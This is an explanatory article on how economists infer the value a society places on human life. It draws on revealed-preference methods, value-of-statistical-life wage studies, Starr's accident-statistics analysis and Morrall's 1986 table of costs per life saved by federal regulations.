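# Inferring a society's values from its regulations and collective behaviour

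## How a decision implies a value

Societies trade money, time and convenience against human lives. A road agency can straighten a dangerous bend or spend the money elsewhere, a legislature can lower a speed limit or let drivers save time, and a worker can take a riskier job for higher pay. Economists use choices like these to estimate what the choosers value, and how much. They call a preference inferred from a choice a *revealed preference* and one inferred from survey answers a *stated preference*. When the chooser is a government, the result is usually an *implied value*, which is the value the decision-maker would need to hold for the decision to make sense. Inferring it requires assumptions about the decision-maker's beliefs, options and aims, and these assumptions cause most of the difficulty.

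An early example is a 1963 Harvard dissertation by Jack Carlson, a former US Air Force fighter pilot. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, recounts two calculations from it. The first used the emergency procedures in an Air Force manual for pilots who had lost the artificial "feel" of their flight controls. If pilots followed the guidance on when to eject and when to attempt a landing, more of them would survive, but the Air Force would lose more aircraft. From this trade-off, Carlson derived a value of about $270,000 per pilot. The second calculation concerned an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, which the Air Force initially estimated would cost $80 million to design. Carlson allowed for typical cost overruns, added annual maintenance and depreciation, assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and arrived at $1.17 million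 to $9.0 million per pilot.

The Air Force's two implied values for the same men differ by a factor of between four and thirty-three, but Banzhaf points out that they are consistent because both are lower bounds. Each decision shows only that the Air Force would pay at least that much. An Air Force that valued a pilot at $10 million would have made both choices. Carlson concluded that the cost of training a pilot easily justified $270,000, so the lower figure need not reflect any regard for life as such.

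The idea was already familiar at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts ran more than 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers through a model that maximised damage for a fixed budget of dollars and fissile material. In 1950 they recommended using large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. They had given the lives of the crews no weight, and Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. In a memorandum that year, the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer suggested that planners value the loss of a man at the most they would sacrifice to save him. For example, if they would sacrifice $15,000 of equipment to save a man whose replacement costs $10,000 to train, they value him above his training cost.

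Hirshleifer and five colleagues took this further in 1951 by suggesting that analysts could work out the most efficient combinations of lives and dollars and let the generals pick one. The generals' choice would imply an exchange rate between lives and dollars, which the designers of the next system could use. Not everyone at RAND liked this. Charles Hitch, one of the six, wrote with Roland McKean in 1960 that past decisions might help with particular problems but gave no generally valid measure of the value of life.

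### The value of a statistical life

Carlson and the RAND economists treated the public authority's willingness to pay as the one that mattered. But in a 1968 essay Thomas Schelling, who had advised Carlson, asked "Worth to whom?", and his answer was the people who may die. Those people cannot sensibly name a price for their own lives, but they do trade money for small changes in their risk of death. The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the rate at which they make that trade, scaled up to one expected death.

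In a worked example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010), 100,000 people would each pay an average of $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. The calculation is

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $50 ÷ (1/100,000) = $5 million.

Together, the 100,000 people pay $5 million and can expect one fewer death among them, though nobody can tell whose. No individual has offered to pay $5 million, and most could not. This is why the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that reviews American regulations, tells agencies that the figure does not apply to an identifiable person or to a very large change in one person's risk. In *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, Cameron (2010) wanted economists to drop that term and speak of "willingness to swap" other goods for a tiny reduction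 in the chance of sudden death, but the old term is still in use.

Carlson had the figures to compute a VSL but did not. He estimated that a peacetime pilot accepted an added yearly risk of death of roughly 2.3 to 4.6 in a thousand for $2,280 of extra pay. Banzhaf divides the pay by the risk and gets a VSL of $491,000 to $983,000. (Banzhaf prints the risks as percentage points, but his result follows only if they are probabilities.) The whole range is below the $1.17 million floor from the ejection capsule. On these rough numbers, the Air Force was spending more to save a pilot than the pilot's own trade of risk for pay implied, and Carlson sometimes wondered whether the service overvalued its pilots.

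The comparison shows why it matters to keep apart three quantities that public argument often treats as one.

The amount people pay to reduce their own risk, or accept in pay to increase it, is a fact about individuals. Economists estimate it mostly from wages and surveys, and it varies across people and risks.

An official VSL is a planning figure that an agency adopts, usually based on such estimates, and applies to every rule it analyses. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from a formula that adjusts for prices and real incomes, not from a new decision about the worth of a life. Agencies can use different figures. In 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Transportation used $6.0 million while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used nearly $7.9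 million. Agencies can also change their approach. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance on the VSL that it had published less than two years earlier and returned to its previous method. In 1985, an EPA official told a congressional hearing that the agency's figure of $1 million per life was "in essence an arbitrary figure".

A rule's cost per life saved is its net cost divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. This figure depends on engineering and on how many people face the hazard, not on what anyone thinks a life is worth. A rule becomes evidence about values only when someone who could have decided otherwise adopts or rejects it.

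### The bounding rule

Suppose a decision-maker values each life saved at V, and a measure costs C and saves N lives. The measure is worth adopting if V × N is at least C. Adopting it therefore implies that V is at least C/N, and rejecting it implies that V is at most C/N.

Gillette and Hopkins (1988), in *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life*, apply this to two regulations from a list compiled by OMB. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's 1980 space-heater rule cost $70,000 per life saved. The Food and Drug Administration's 1979 ban on DES, a synthetic hormone, in cattle feed cost $132 million per life saved. Adopting the heater rule implies a value of at least $70,000, and rejecting the DES ban would have implied a value below $132 million. Neither bound is very informative, since nearly everyone's valuation would satisfy both. Decisions to adopt cheap measures or reject very expensive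 ones are therefore the least informative. An analyst can learn more from refusals of fairly cheap measures, adoptions of fairly expensive ones, and choices about how strict to make a rule.

An agency's choice of how strict to make a rule puts both a lower and an upper bound on the value it implies for a life. A hypothetical safety standard could have three versions. The mild one costs $10 million and saves 10 lives, the middle one costs $40 million and saves 15, and the strict one costs $100 million and saves 17. An agency that picks the middle version pays an extra $30 million to save 5 more lives, which implies a value of at least $6 million per life. It declines to pay a further $60 million to save 2 more, which implies a value of at most $30 million. These bounds come from the *marginal cost*, the cost of saving one more life by making the measure slightly stricter or larger. The average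 cost of the middle version, about $2.7 million per life, would badly understate the lower bound.

Two lower bounds can never contradict each other, as Carlson's figures illustrate. A contradiction requires the same chooser to adopt one measure and refuse another that costs less per life saved, such as buying lives at $9 million each and turning down others at $1 million. Even then, the conclusion holds only under four assumptions, and the ejection capsule shows how heavily it depends on them.

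One requirement is that the analyst knows what the alternatives were. Carlson in effect compared the capsule with doing nothing. If the Air Force had been choosing between the capsule and a simpler device that saved nearly as many men for much less money, choosing the capsule would have implied a far higher minimum value per life, because the extra spending would have saved only a few more men.

The inference also assumes that the decision-maker's beliefs were accurate, or at least that the analyst used the same beliefs. Carlson included typical overruns in his cost estimate. If the commanders believed the initial estimate of $80 million, they expected to pay less per life saved than he calculated, and their decision implies a lower minimum value for a life.

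The analyst also has to assume that the measure brought no other benefits, or subtract them. If the side benefits are worth B, adoption implies only that V is at least (C − B)/N. Carlson suggested that the Air Force might have been partly buying morale, since an expensive escape system signals to air crews that their commanders value them. Any such effect means that the figure overstates the value of the lives. He also noted that commanders such as General LeMay were often former pilots who identified with the men at risk. Because of that sympathy, the figure is sound for those commanders but a doubtful guide to anyone else's values.

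Finally, the decision-maker must have been free to choose. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule on automatic systems for preventing train collisions, and in its analysis it valued each statistical life at $6 million. Congress had already required these systems in a 2008 statute. The agency could not have refused to issue the rule, so the rule is not evidence of how the agency itself valued passengers' lives, whatever it cost.

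### Why one chooser would equalise marginal cost

The bounding rule gives a range for V, but a related principle can detect waste without any estimate of V. Suppose an official controls two programmes and wants to save as many lives as the budget allows. The next life costs $1 million to save in one programme and $50 million in the other. Moving $50 million from the expensive programme to the cheap one loses one life and saves fifty, a net gain of forty-nine at no extra cost. As money moves, the next life costs more to save in the growing programme, which uses up its cheapest opportunities, and less in the shrinking one, which cuts its least cost-effective spending first. The official should keep moving money until the next life costs the same to save in both.

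This holds whether the official thinks a life is worth $2 million or $200 million. The total budget may reflect a value of life, but the split between programmes should not, provided the official regards all the lives alike. *Where Now for Saving Lives?* (Zeckhauser and Shepard, 1976) draws a corresponding distinction between saving more lives with the money a society already gives up and changing how much it gives up to match what its members want. Evening out marginal costs is the first kind of progress.

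Some differences between programmes in cost per life saved are harmless. A programme may have saved lives at an average of $1 million each but have none left to save at that price, because every dangerous heater is already off the market. Another may be impossible to expand gradually. The principle therefore applies to the cost of saving the next life in each programme, and researchers usually have only average costs, which are a rough guide to it.

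### Four readings of a gap

Where a real gap remains, there are at least four possible explanations besides the obvious one, that the government is inconsistent. These explanations imply very different things about values.

The programmes may be saving things that people value differently. Zeckhauser and Shepard observe that analysts may count one policy's benefits in lives and another's in years of life, and that the choice of unit can reverse the ranking. The kind of risk also matters. Gillette and Hopkins cite a survey by the economist W. Kip Viscusi that found plausible grounds for valuing a life at anywhere from $600,000, for high risks that people volunteer for, to $7 million, for remote risks imposed on them, a difference of about twelvefold. If the expensive programme also saves people with forty years left and the cheap one saves people with ten, counting years instead of lives narrows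 the gap by a further factor of four. Together, the two adjustments could just about explain a gap between $1 million and $50 million, but they are far too small to explain one between $70,000 and $132 million.

Some evidence suggests that the public may not accept such adjustments. In one version of a 2003 analysis of an air-pollution plan, the EPA valued a statistical life at $2.3 million for older people and $3.7 million for younger people. Critics called this a "senior death discount", the agency dropped it, and Congress then barred funding for any analysis that used one. An analyst who explains a gap by the ages of the people saved therefore relies on a distinction that Congress has refused to let agencies make in this form.

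A gap can also arise because the decision-makers believed different things about the facts. According to Zeckhauser and Shepard, the two sides of the nuclear power debate disagreed about what nuclear power would cost and how many people it was likely to harm, not about how much money a life is worth. They also give an example in which one of ten substances causes ten cancer deaths a year, but nobody knows which one, and each would cost $1 million to give up. If the costs are yearly too, banning all ten means paying $1 million per death avoided, and a government might decline. If research then narrows the list to two, banning both costs $200,000 per death avoided, and the government might go ahead. An observer who saw only the refusal and the later ban could easily conclude that the government had come to care more about cancer, when only its information had changed.

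The EPA stopped putting a monetary value on deaths avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The agency said its past valuations had been too uncertain. Whether or not that is a good reason, saying that the valuations are too uncertain is different from saying that the lives are worth nothing.

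The law may instead have made the choice. Gillette and Hopkins describe how the EPA of the 1980s read its statutes. When it set national air quality standards, it believed it could consider only public health. For new industrial sources of pollution it considered costs but not the benefits of cleaner air, and for uranium mill waste it could consider all of these factors. An agency with a fixed view of the value of life would produce very different costs per life saved under those three instructions. The Delaney Clause, a provision of American food and drug law, prohibits any food additive, colour additive or animal drug found to cause cancer, however small the risk, so an agency that bans an animal drug at $132 million per life may simply be obeying the law. Separate budgets have a similar effect, because an official who cannot move money between programmes cannot equalise their marginal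 costs.

In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a law requiring workplace protection "to the extent feasible" called for standards that were capable of being done, rather than standards set by weighing costs and benefits. Gillette and Hopkins reply that nearly any standard can be met at some cost, so someone still has to decide when the next improvement is not worth having. That seems right, because the statute narrows the choice without removing it. Whatever the statute does settle is evidence about the values of the legislators who passed it.

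Finally, the decisions may have been made by different bodies rather than a single chooser. Gillette and Hopkins found economists at the Consumer Product Safety Commission using $1 million to $2 million per statistical life, EPA staff using $400,000 to $7 million, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applying a radiation standard that by one calculation came to $7.4 million. OMB staff told them that they would generally accept rules costing less than $2 million per life and would be skeptical of rules costing much more, but the independent commissions did not consider themselves subject to OMB's review. Each body could be consistent and the government as a whole would still show large gaps. In that case the gaps result from a failure to coordinate, and no single value explains them.

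The costs and death counts alone are not enough to distinguish these readings. Economists call this a problem of *identification*, the question of whether the data, combined with stated assumptions, support only one answer or fit several equally well. Distinguishing the readings requires other evidence, such as what the agency predicted at the time, what its statute allowed, who had the power to refuse, and what the public says when asked.

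It is also unclear what it would mean for a society to hold a value. On one view, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, we attribute beliefs and values to something in order to predict it, and the attribution is justified to the extent that the predictions succeed. "The United States values a life at $5 million" would then be a fair statement if it let us predict which rules the government adopts better than rival descriptions did, such as one that gave each agency its own figure or one that mentioned only statutes. A stricter view requires a subject that actually holds the value, and a collection of agencies, courts and voters may not be one. On that view, the statement has to be shorthand for a claim about particular people. These could be the officials who made the decision, which is how Carlson read his evidence, or the members of the public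 whose lives are at risk, to whom Schelling thought the valuation belonged. A decision can be poor evidence of the public's values even when it is good evidence of the officials' values.

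## Values inferred from people's own choices about risk

The most direct evidence of what people think their own safety is worth comes from choices they make for themselves, especially which jobs they take. If employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, the extra pay should show how much money workers want for accepting a small additional risk of death. Sometimes the premium is explicit. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, mentions that elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo received an extra $1,000 a year because elephants pose the greatest risk to zookeepers. Usually employers include the premium in the overall wage, so economists have to estimate it.

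### How a wage study works

Comparing average pay in safe and dangerous jobs would give the wrong answer, because the best-paid jobs tend to be safe. People choose more safety as they get richer, and one way to get it is to work in an office. The analyst therefore has to compare workers who are alike in other respects.

Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, set out the usual procedure. The analyst begins with a survey that records each worker's wage, education, experience, age and union membership, along with features of the job such as its industry and the physical effort it takes. To each worker the analyst attaches a yearly risk of dying at work, normally the average for that worker's industry or occupation over several years. The next step is to fit an equation of this form to the whole sample:

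wage = a + b × (risk of death) + c × (risk of injury) + d × (worker's characteristics) + e × (job's characteristics) + error

The coefficient b is the extra pay that goes with extra risk of death among workers who match on everything else in the equation. Suppose that b implies 45 cents more an hour for an additional yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Over a working year of 2,000 hours that comes to $900, so

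VSL = $900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9 million.

Many researchers use the logarithm of the wage instead, so b gives a percentage. A premium of 1.8% on a salary of $50,000 is again $900.

Viscusi puts the average value of a statistical life from American labour markets at about $9 million. The average American worker faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 25,000 of dying on the job, so the implied wage premium is only $360 a year, and researchers have to detect it among all the other reasons wages differ.

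Workers who mind danger least tend to take the most dangerous jobs, so the pay in those jobs shows what those workers accept. An office worker might demand far more to do the same work.

### What the reviews found

Viscusi and Aldy reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries. Half of the American studies put the value of a statistical life (VSL) between $5 million and $12 million, with a median of about $7 million in 2000 dollars. The studies they trusted most, several of them Viscusi's own, gave similar figures. In most rich countries, the premium for risk was between 1% and 2% of pay. British results varied widely. One analysis gave about $18 million for the whole workforce and up to $68 million for non-manual workers, which Viscusi and Aldy thought implausible. For India, one researcher's studies of the same wages and risks produced values that differed by nearly a factor of four,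 depending on the statistical specification.

Richer people pay more for safety, and economists measure this with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Viscusi and Aldy estimated it at 0.5 to 0.6. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) used 953 estimates from 68 studies and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States but slightly more than 1 elsewhere.

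The difference matters because most countries have no reliable studies of their own. For these countries, analysts can multiply an American VSL by the ratio of the country's income to American income, raised to the power of the elasticity. If a country has a tenth of American income, a VSL of $9.6 million becomes $960,000 with an elasticity of 1 and about $2.4 million with an elasticity of 0.6. Viscusi and Masterman used an elasticity of 1 to extrapolate values for 189 countries, from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. None of the underlying studies covered a low-income country, so the figure for Burundi is not based on choices Burundians made.

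### Correcting for unpublished results

Economic theory predicts that workers want more pay for more risk. A researcher who finds no premium, or a negative one, may therefore suspect a mistake and not report the result, or a journal may reject the paper. This publication bias makes the average published estimate too high. Suppose the true VSL is $3 million and two small, imprecise studies produce estimates of –$1 million and $7 million. Their average is correct, but if only the second is published, readers see an estimate of $7 million.

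Analysts can look for this pattern because imprecise estimates should scatter evenly above and below precise ones. If the imprecise estimates are mostly high, some low ones are probably missing. The usual correction is to add each estimate's standard error, a measure of its imprecision, to the regression that combines the studies, and then estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. This assumes that a study's precision is unrelated to the true VSL of its workers. That may not hold if, for example, VSLs in safe occupations are both higher and harder to measure.

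Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles used this kind of method in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (2012) and found that correcting for selection cut the average estimate from wage studies by 70–80%, which would reduce $10 million to $2–3 million. Viscusi replied in *The Role of Publication Selection Bias* that the problem is much smaller in studies that use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, an American count of deaths at work that began in 1992, and he found no statistically significant bias in those studies. Viscusi and Masterman's preferred figure of $9.6 million comes from studies of this kind and is corrected for selection. The uncorrected mean of the census-based estimates in their sample is $11.1 million.

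The two results are compatible if the older studies, which had poorer data, suffered more from selection. That would be a reason to rely on the newer ones, although they may still have a bias that is not statistically significant. Consumer prices rose by nearly 40% between 2000 and 2015, so Viscusi and Aldy's $7 million and Viscusi and Masterman's $9.6 million are almost the same amount in real terms. But if the older studies did suffer more from selection, this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because researchers who discard results that look wrong judge them partly by earlier results. Viscusi and Masterman think that researchers outside the United States judged their results by American estimates in this way. Surveys have the same problem. According to *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates*, selection accounts for about 90% of the mean published VSL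 from surveys.

Several reviews estimate the value of a statistical life, but they differ in which studies they include and how they weight them. Banzhaf (2021), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, combined six of these reviews and estimated a central value of $7.0 million, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million. Combining studies is difficult when some report a single estimate and others report dozens, so Newbold, Dockins and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life*.

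The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) limited its recent global review to studies from 2009 to 2024, partly because newer studies should better reflect current preferences. Its analysts expected this limit to make little difference to the basic estimates, but they found limited evidence on whether people's valuations are stable (*Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*). In one repeated survey in China, the VSL rose 25-fold in eleven years. Income growth could explain that rise only if the income elasticity of the VSL were about 3, far above the usual estimates.

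### Seat belts and cars

Choices outside work provide a partial check. Viscusi and Aldy describe a 1979 study in which the economist Glenn Blomquist measured what drivers give up for a seat belt's protection by the time it takes to fasten the belt. He assumed that it took 8 seconds and valued the time at the driver's wage.

Suppose a driver makes 1,500 trips a year and takes eight seconds to fasten the belt each time. That adds up to three hours and twenty minutes a year, which costs $60 at $18 an hour. If the belt reduces the driver's yearly risk of death by 1 in 20,000, wearing it implies a VSL of at least $60 × 20,000 = $1.2 million, and leaving it off implies a lower one. But if the driver would also pay $60 a year to avoid the belt's discomfort, the threshold doubles to $2.4 million. Blomquist did not observe how long drivers took to fasten their belts, and his calculation left out discomfort.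 An analyst who ignores such a cost would underestimate how much drivers who leave the belt off value their lives.

Car prices avoid this problem because the analyst can observe what buyers pay. Researchers regress the price of each model on its size, power, reliability, fuel economy and fatal accident rate, and use the coefficient on the accident rate to estimate the value of safety. Viscusi and Aldy found that studies of consumer choices generally gave VSLs somewhat lower than those from wage studies, but of the same order of magnitude. Some of the gap arises because purchases such as smoke detectors are yes-or-no decisions, so the price sets only a lower bound on what the buyer would have paid.

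### Objections to the wage evidence

A wage premium measures what workers value only if they know the risks they are taking. Most researchers use official death rates because few have asked workers what they believe. In a Taiwanese study, petrochemical workers perceived a risk about 35% higher than the published rate. If workers everywhere overestimated risks by that much, they would demand pay for dangers larger than the real ones, and VSLs calculated from official rates would be 35% too high. If they underestimated risks, the VSLs would be too low.

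Some studies have used workers' own assessments of risk instead of official figures. For non-fatal injuries, the two gave similar premiums. For deaths, they differed in a survey of about 200 workers in Montreal, where perceived risks produced a VSL of $18 million to $20 million and official risks produced no statistically significant premium. A study of more than 30,000 Quebec workers, using official risk data from the same source, did find a premium. The small sample may explain the odd result in Montreal, but it remains unclear how accurate workers' beliefs are.

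Workers also need alternatives. In a town with one large employer, someone may take a dangerous job for little extra pay because the other option is unemployment. Their choice shows that they prefer the job to unemployment, but it reveals very little about how much they value safety. Comparing union and non-union workers gives some indication of how much this matters. Viscusi and Aldy found ten American studies of fatal risk that made this comparison. Nine found larger premiums for union members, and several found no premium or a negative one for non-union workers. The likelier reason is that unions tell their members about hazards and bargain over them, not that non-union workers care less about dying. The premium therefore probably depends on information and bargaining power as well as on preferences. Results from other countries are mixed, and some British and Canadian studies found larger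 premiums for non-union workers.

Workers and jobs also differ in ways the surveys do not record, and these differences bias the estimates in both directions. Dangerous jobs are often noisy, hot or exhausting, and if the equation leaves out these features, the analyst will attribute to risk some of the pay that compensates for discomfort. More capable workers can command both higher pay and safer conditions, so if the survey does not measure ability, danger will appear to go with low pay. One group of economists calculated that this could bias the estimated premium downwards by about 50%, or even make it negative. Two others pointed out that people who are good at avoiding accidents may choose risky jobs, where they are safer than the average figures indicate. Their simulations suggested that the usual method could then overstate the premium by a factor of four.

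Errors in the risk data also matter. If the errors are random, the estimated premium tends towards

b × S ÷ (S + N),

where b is the true premium, S is the variation in workers' real risks and N is the variation due to error. When half of the variation in the recorded risks is error, the estimated VSL is half the true one. Several early studies used insurance figures for 37 occupations that counted all deaths among people in an occupation, whether or not the job had caused them. Actors appeared to have one of the most dangerous jobs. Even with good figures, analysts may attach them to the wrong people. When researchers compared what workers and their employers reported in a 1977 survey, the two agreed on the worker's industry in 84% of cases and on the occupation in only 58%.

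The census of workplace deaths answers part of this objection. Its compilers use death certificates, workers' compensation records and government reports, whereas earlier official figures came from a sample of employers. This improves the count of deaths, but analysts usually still assign each worker the average risk for a group. The census also doesn't record what workers believed about the risk, or whether their jobs were unpleasant in other ways.

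Studies that follow the same people over time can account for some unrecorded differences between workers. If a man moves from a safe job to a dangerous one, the analyst can compare his pay before and after. His ability, caution and family background stay roughly constant, so they cannot explain the change. Viscusi and Aldy describe a 1980 study by the economist Charles Brown, who followed young American men from 1966 to 1973. He found a statistically significant premium for risk of death, nearly three times as large as an earlier study had found with the same risk data. This is evidence that the premium is not just due to fixed differences between people. But Brown used the insurance figures described above, and his results for other unpleasant features of jobs did not fit the theory. People also change jobs for reasons that affect their pay, such as a promotion or a layoff, and following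 them over time does not remove these effects.

Some critics argue that the apparent premium for risk is a difference in pay between industries. Mining, for example, might pay well for reasons unrelated to its dangers. Viscusi and Aldy reply that many researchers have controlled for the worker's industry and still found a premium. In one such study, the coefficient on risk rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0023. However, if the analyst knows only the average risk in each industry, controlling for every industry leaves no variation in risk from which to estimate a premium. Analysts then have to control for broad industry groups instead and assume that pay does not differ between the industries within a group for reasons other than risk.

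The wage evidence supports the claim that American workers give up meaningful amounts of money for small reductions in risk, and that their average VSL is probably in the millions of dollars. It cannot narrow that range much, because the known biases are large and push the estimate in different directions.

### What an average hides

Even a perfect estimate of the average VSL might not match anyone's own VSL. If half of a population has a VSL of $2 million and the other half $18 million, the average is $10 million, and a regulator using that figure would approve a rule that costs $6 million per life saved. If everyone has to pay for their own protection, the first group pays three times what they think it is worth, and the second pays a third of what they would have been willing to pay. The average does correctly summarise how much the whole population would pay for an equal reduction in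 everyone's risk.

Differences this large are realistic. According to Viscusi, workers in high-risk jobs have VSLs far below $9 million, while those in safer jobs have VSLs of $20 million or more. This partly reflects attitudes to danger. Smokers and people who do not wear seat belts, for example, receive less extra pay for the risk of injury at work. The differences also partly reflect income, and a low VSL may mean only that someone has more urgent uses for the money.

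Broughel, in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, objects that using a single average breaks the link between official figures and people's own preferences, which is supposed to be the method's main attraction. He points out that poorer people can lose from a rule if they bear much of its cost. Agencies use an average because it is simpler and avoids assigning lower values to the lives of the poor. Those reasons come from a view about equal treatment and could not have been inferred from the wages.

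In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, the economist Alan Kirman (1992) criticised economic models that replace millions of different people with a single "representative" consumer. Even if every individual chooses consistently, the group's total purchases may not look like the choices of any consistent person.

For example, suppose two households each have $12 to spend on safety equipment and travel. One always buys six units of safety equipment first, and the other always buys six units of travel first. Each then spends whatever is left on the other good.

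| Prices | First household buys | Second household buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety $2, travel $1 | 6 safety, 0 travel | 3 safety, 6 travel | 9 safety, 6 travel |
| Safety $1, travel $2 | 6 safety, 3 travel | 0 safety, 6 travel | 6 safety, 9 travel |

At the first set of prices, the two households together had $24 and bought the first combination of goods, although the second would have cost them only $21. At the second set of prices, they bought the second combination, although the first would have cost them $21. An observer who treated them as one person would conclude that this person prefers each combination to the other, even though neither household changed its mind or made a mistake.

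Kirman also describes cases in which the group's choices do look like those of a consistent person, but that imaginary person prefers one situation while every real member of the group prefers another. Economists can rule out such cases by assuming, for example, that everyone has identical tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions whatever their income, but few would believe that of a real population. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, found that a representative agent exists only under strong restrictions on individual preferences. Kirman was writing about models of whole economies, and his argument does not make an average VSL useless for adding up what people would pay. But it does undermine the inference that a population has a preference of its own because its members' combined behaviour seems to show one.

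### Reading acceptable risk from accident statistics

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from accident records how much risk a society would accept from new technologies such as nuclear power. He assumed that these records reveal consistent patterns in the risks people accept, and that the patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction. For activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, he estimated the risk of death and the benefit per person in dollars, and plotted one against the other.

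Starr drew three tentative conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. And the risk of death from disease seemed to be a yardstick for how much other risk people would accept.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and could not reproduce the pattern. Part of Starr's evidence for the third-power rule was that miners' accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But miners would be paid something even if mining were safe. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the basic work, the relationship between risk and the remaining pay was almost linear.

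Otway and Cohen found that, in the curve that best fitted Starr's points for voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, not 3. Starr had only four points for involuntary activities, and he had placed one, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. Without it, the best fit was about the sixth power. The two fitted curves crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks was not a constant 1,000. Otway and Cohen thought there were too few points to justify fitting any curve, including their own, and concluded that the results depended too heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

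Otway and Cohen used electricity to show how heavily Starr's results depend on the way benefits are estimated. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, based on the national income that might be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method, based on the output of the utility industry, gave at most about $100. Under Starr's rule that acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap he found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

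Better measurements would not fix the method, because death records don't show what people thought of the risk. Otway and Cohen noted that people respond to risks as they perceive them, and that other conditions change at the same time. Starr had observed that car travel spread as it became safer, but Americans' disposable income also rose about fourfold over the same period, and more of them could afford a car.

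The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that people who tolerate a risk do not necessarily accept it. Residents near a polluting power station may think the electricity is worth the danger, but they may also be unaware of the danger, unable to afford to move, or on the losing side of a political fight to close the plant. The death rate could be the same in every case. This is a particular problem for involuntary risks, because the people exposed did not choose the level of risk, which may reflect the priorities of the utility and its regulators more than their own.

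## Comparing the cost per life saved across regulations

Wage studies suggest that Americans value a statistical life in the millions of dollars. In 1986, the OMB economist John Morrall published a table of safety and health rules the federal government had considered, with estimated costs ranging from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved. Scholars and politicians have cited the table ever since as evidence that the government protects lives haphazardly. If they are right, American regulations do not imply any single value of life. But much of the range comes from Morrall's analytical choices, and many of the most expensive rules never took effect.

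### How Morrall built his table

Morrall (1986), in *A Review of the Record*, examined 44 federal rules from seven agencies that were meant to reduce the risk of death. He chose rules for which reasonably complete figures on risks, benefits and costs existed when the agency was deciding. Agencies had issued 26 of them as final rules and rejected eight, and ten were still proposals. Most of the figures came from impact statements that presidential orders required agencies to write, so they reflect what officials expected rather than what the rules later did.

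Morrall sometimes changed the agencies' predictions, however. When an agency gave a range of risk estimates and relied on the highest, he used an intermediate figure or the one he thought most reliable. In twelve cases he took an estimate from published studies. For a workplace rule on the chemical ethylene oxide, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had extrapolated from an animal experiment, and Morrall substituted an EPA estimate that drew on human data. When an agency assumed that a safety rule would prevent every relevant accident, he often assumed that it would prevent about half. He mostly left the cost estimates alone. He thought that agencies have reasons to understate costs, but that firms often find unexpectedly cheap ways to comply.

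He also subtracted monetary benefits, such as avoided property damage, from the cost, and counted 50 avoided hospitalisations or two avoided permanent disabilities as one life saved. He discounted both costs and benefits at 10% a year, so a life saved ten years from now counts as 1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or about 0.39, of a life saved today.

These are some of the entries in the table *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*. Costs are in 1984 dollars. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

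| Rule | Agency and year | Status | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering column protection | NHTSA, 1967 | Final | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Air bags or automatic seat belts | NHTSA, 1984 | Final | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Labelling of workplace chemicals | OSHA, 1983 | Final | 200 | $1.8 million |
| Workplace asbestos | OSHA, 1972 | Final | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Workplace arsenic | OSHA, 1978 | Final | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
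| DES in cattle feed | FDA, 1979 | Final | 68 | $132 million |
| Arsenic from glass manufacturing | EPA, 1986 | Rejected | 0.25 | $142 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants | EPA, 1984 | Rejected | 0.029 | $820 million |
| Workplace formaldehyde | OSHA, 1985 | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

The lives-saved column shows figures before discounting, but the cost per life uses the discounted figures, so multiplying the two columns does not give a rule's total cost.

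The median cost per life saved was about $2 million for the final rules and $289 million for the rejected ones. Morrall expected the final rules to save 5,381 lives a year, three-quarters of them through four rules on car design. He found the sharpest contrast between rules against accidents and rules against cancer. Among the rules that were not rejected, the median was $500,000 for the 17 accident rules and $37.6 million for the 19 cancer rules. At those costs, $1 billion would save 2,000 people from accidents or 27 from cancer.

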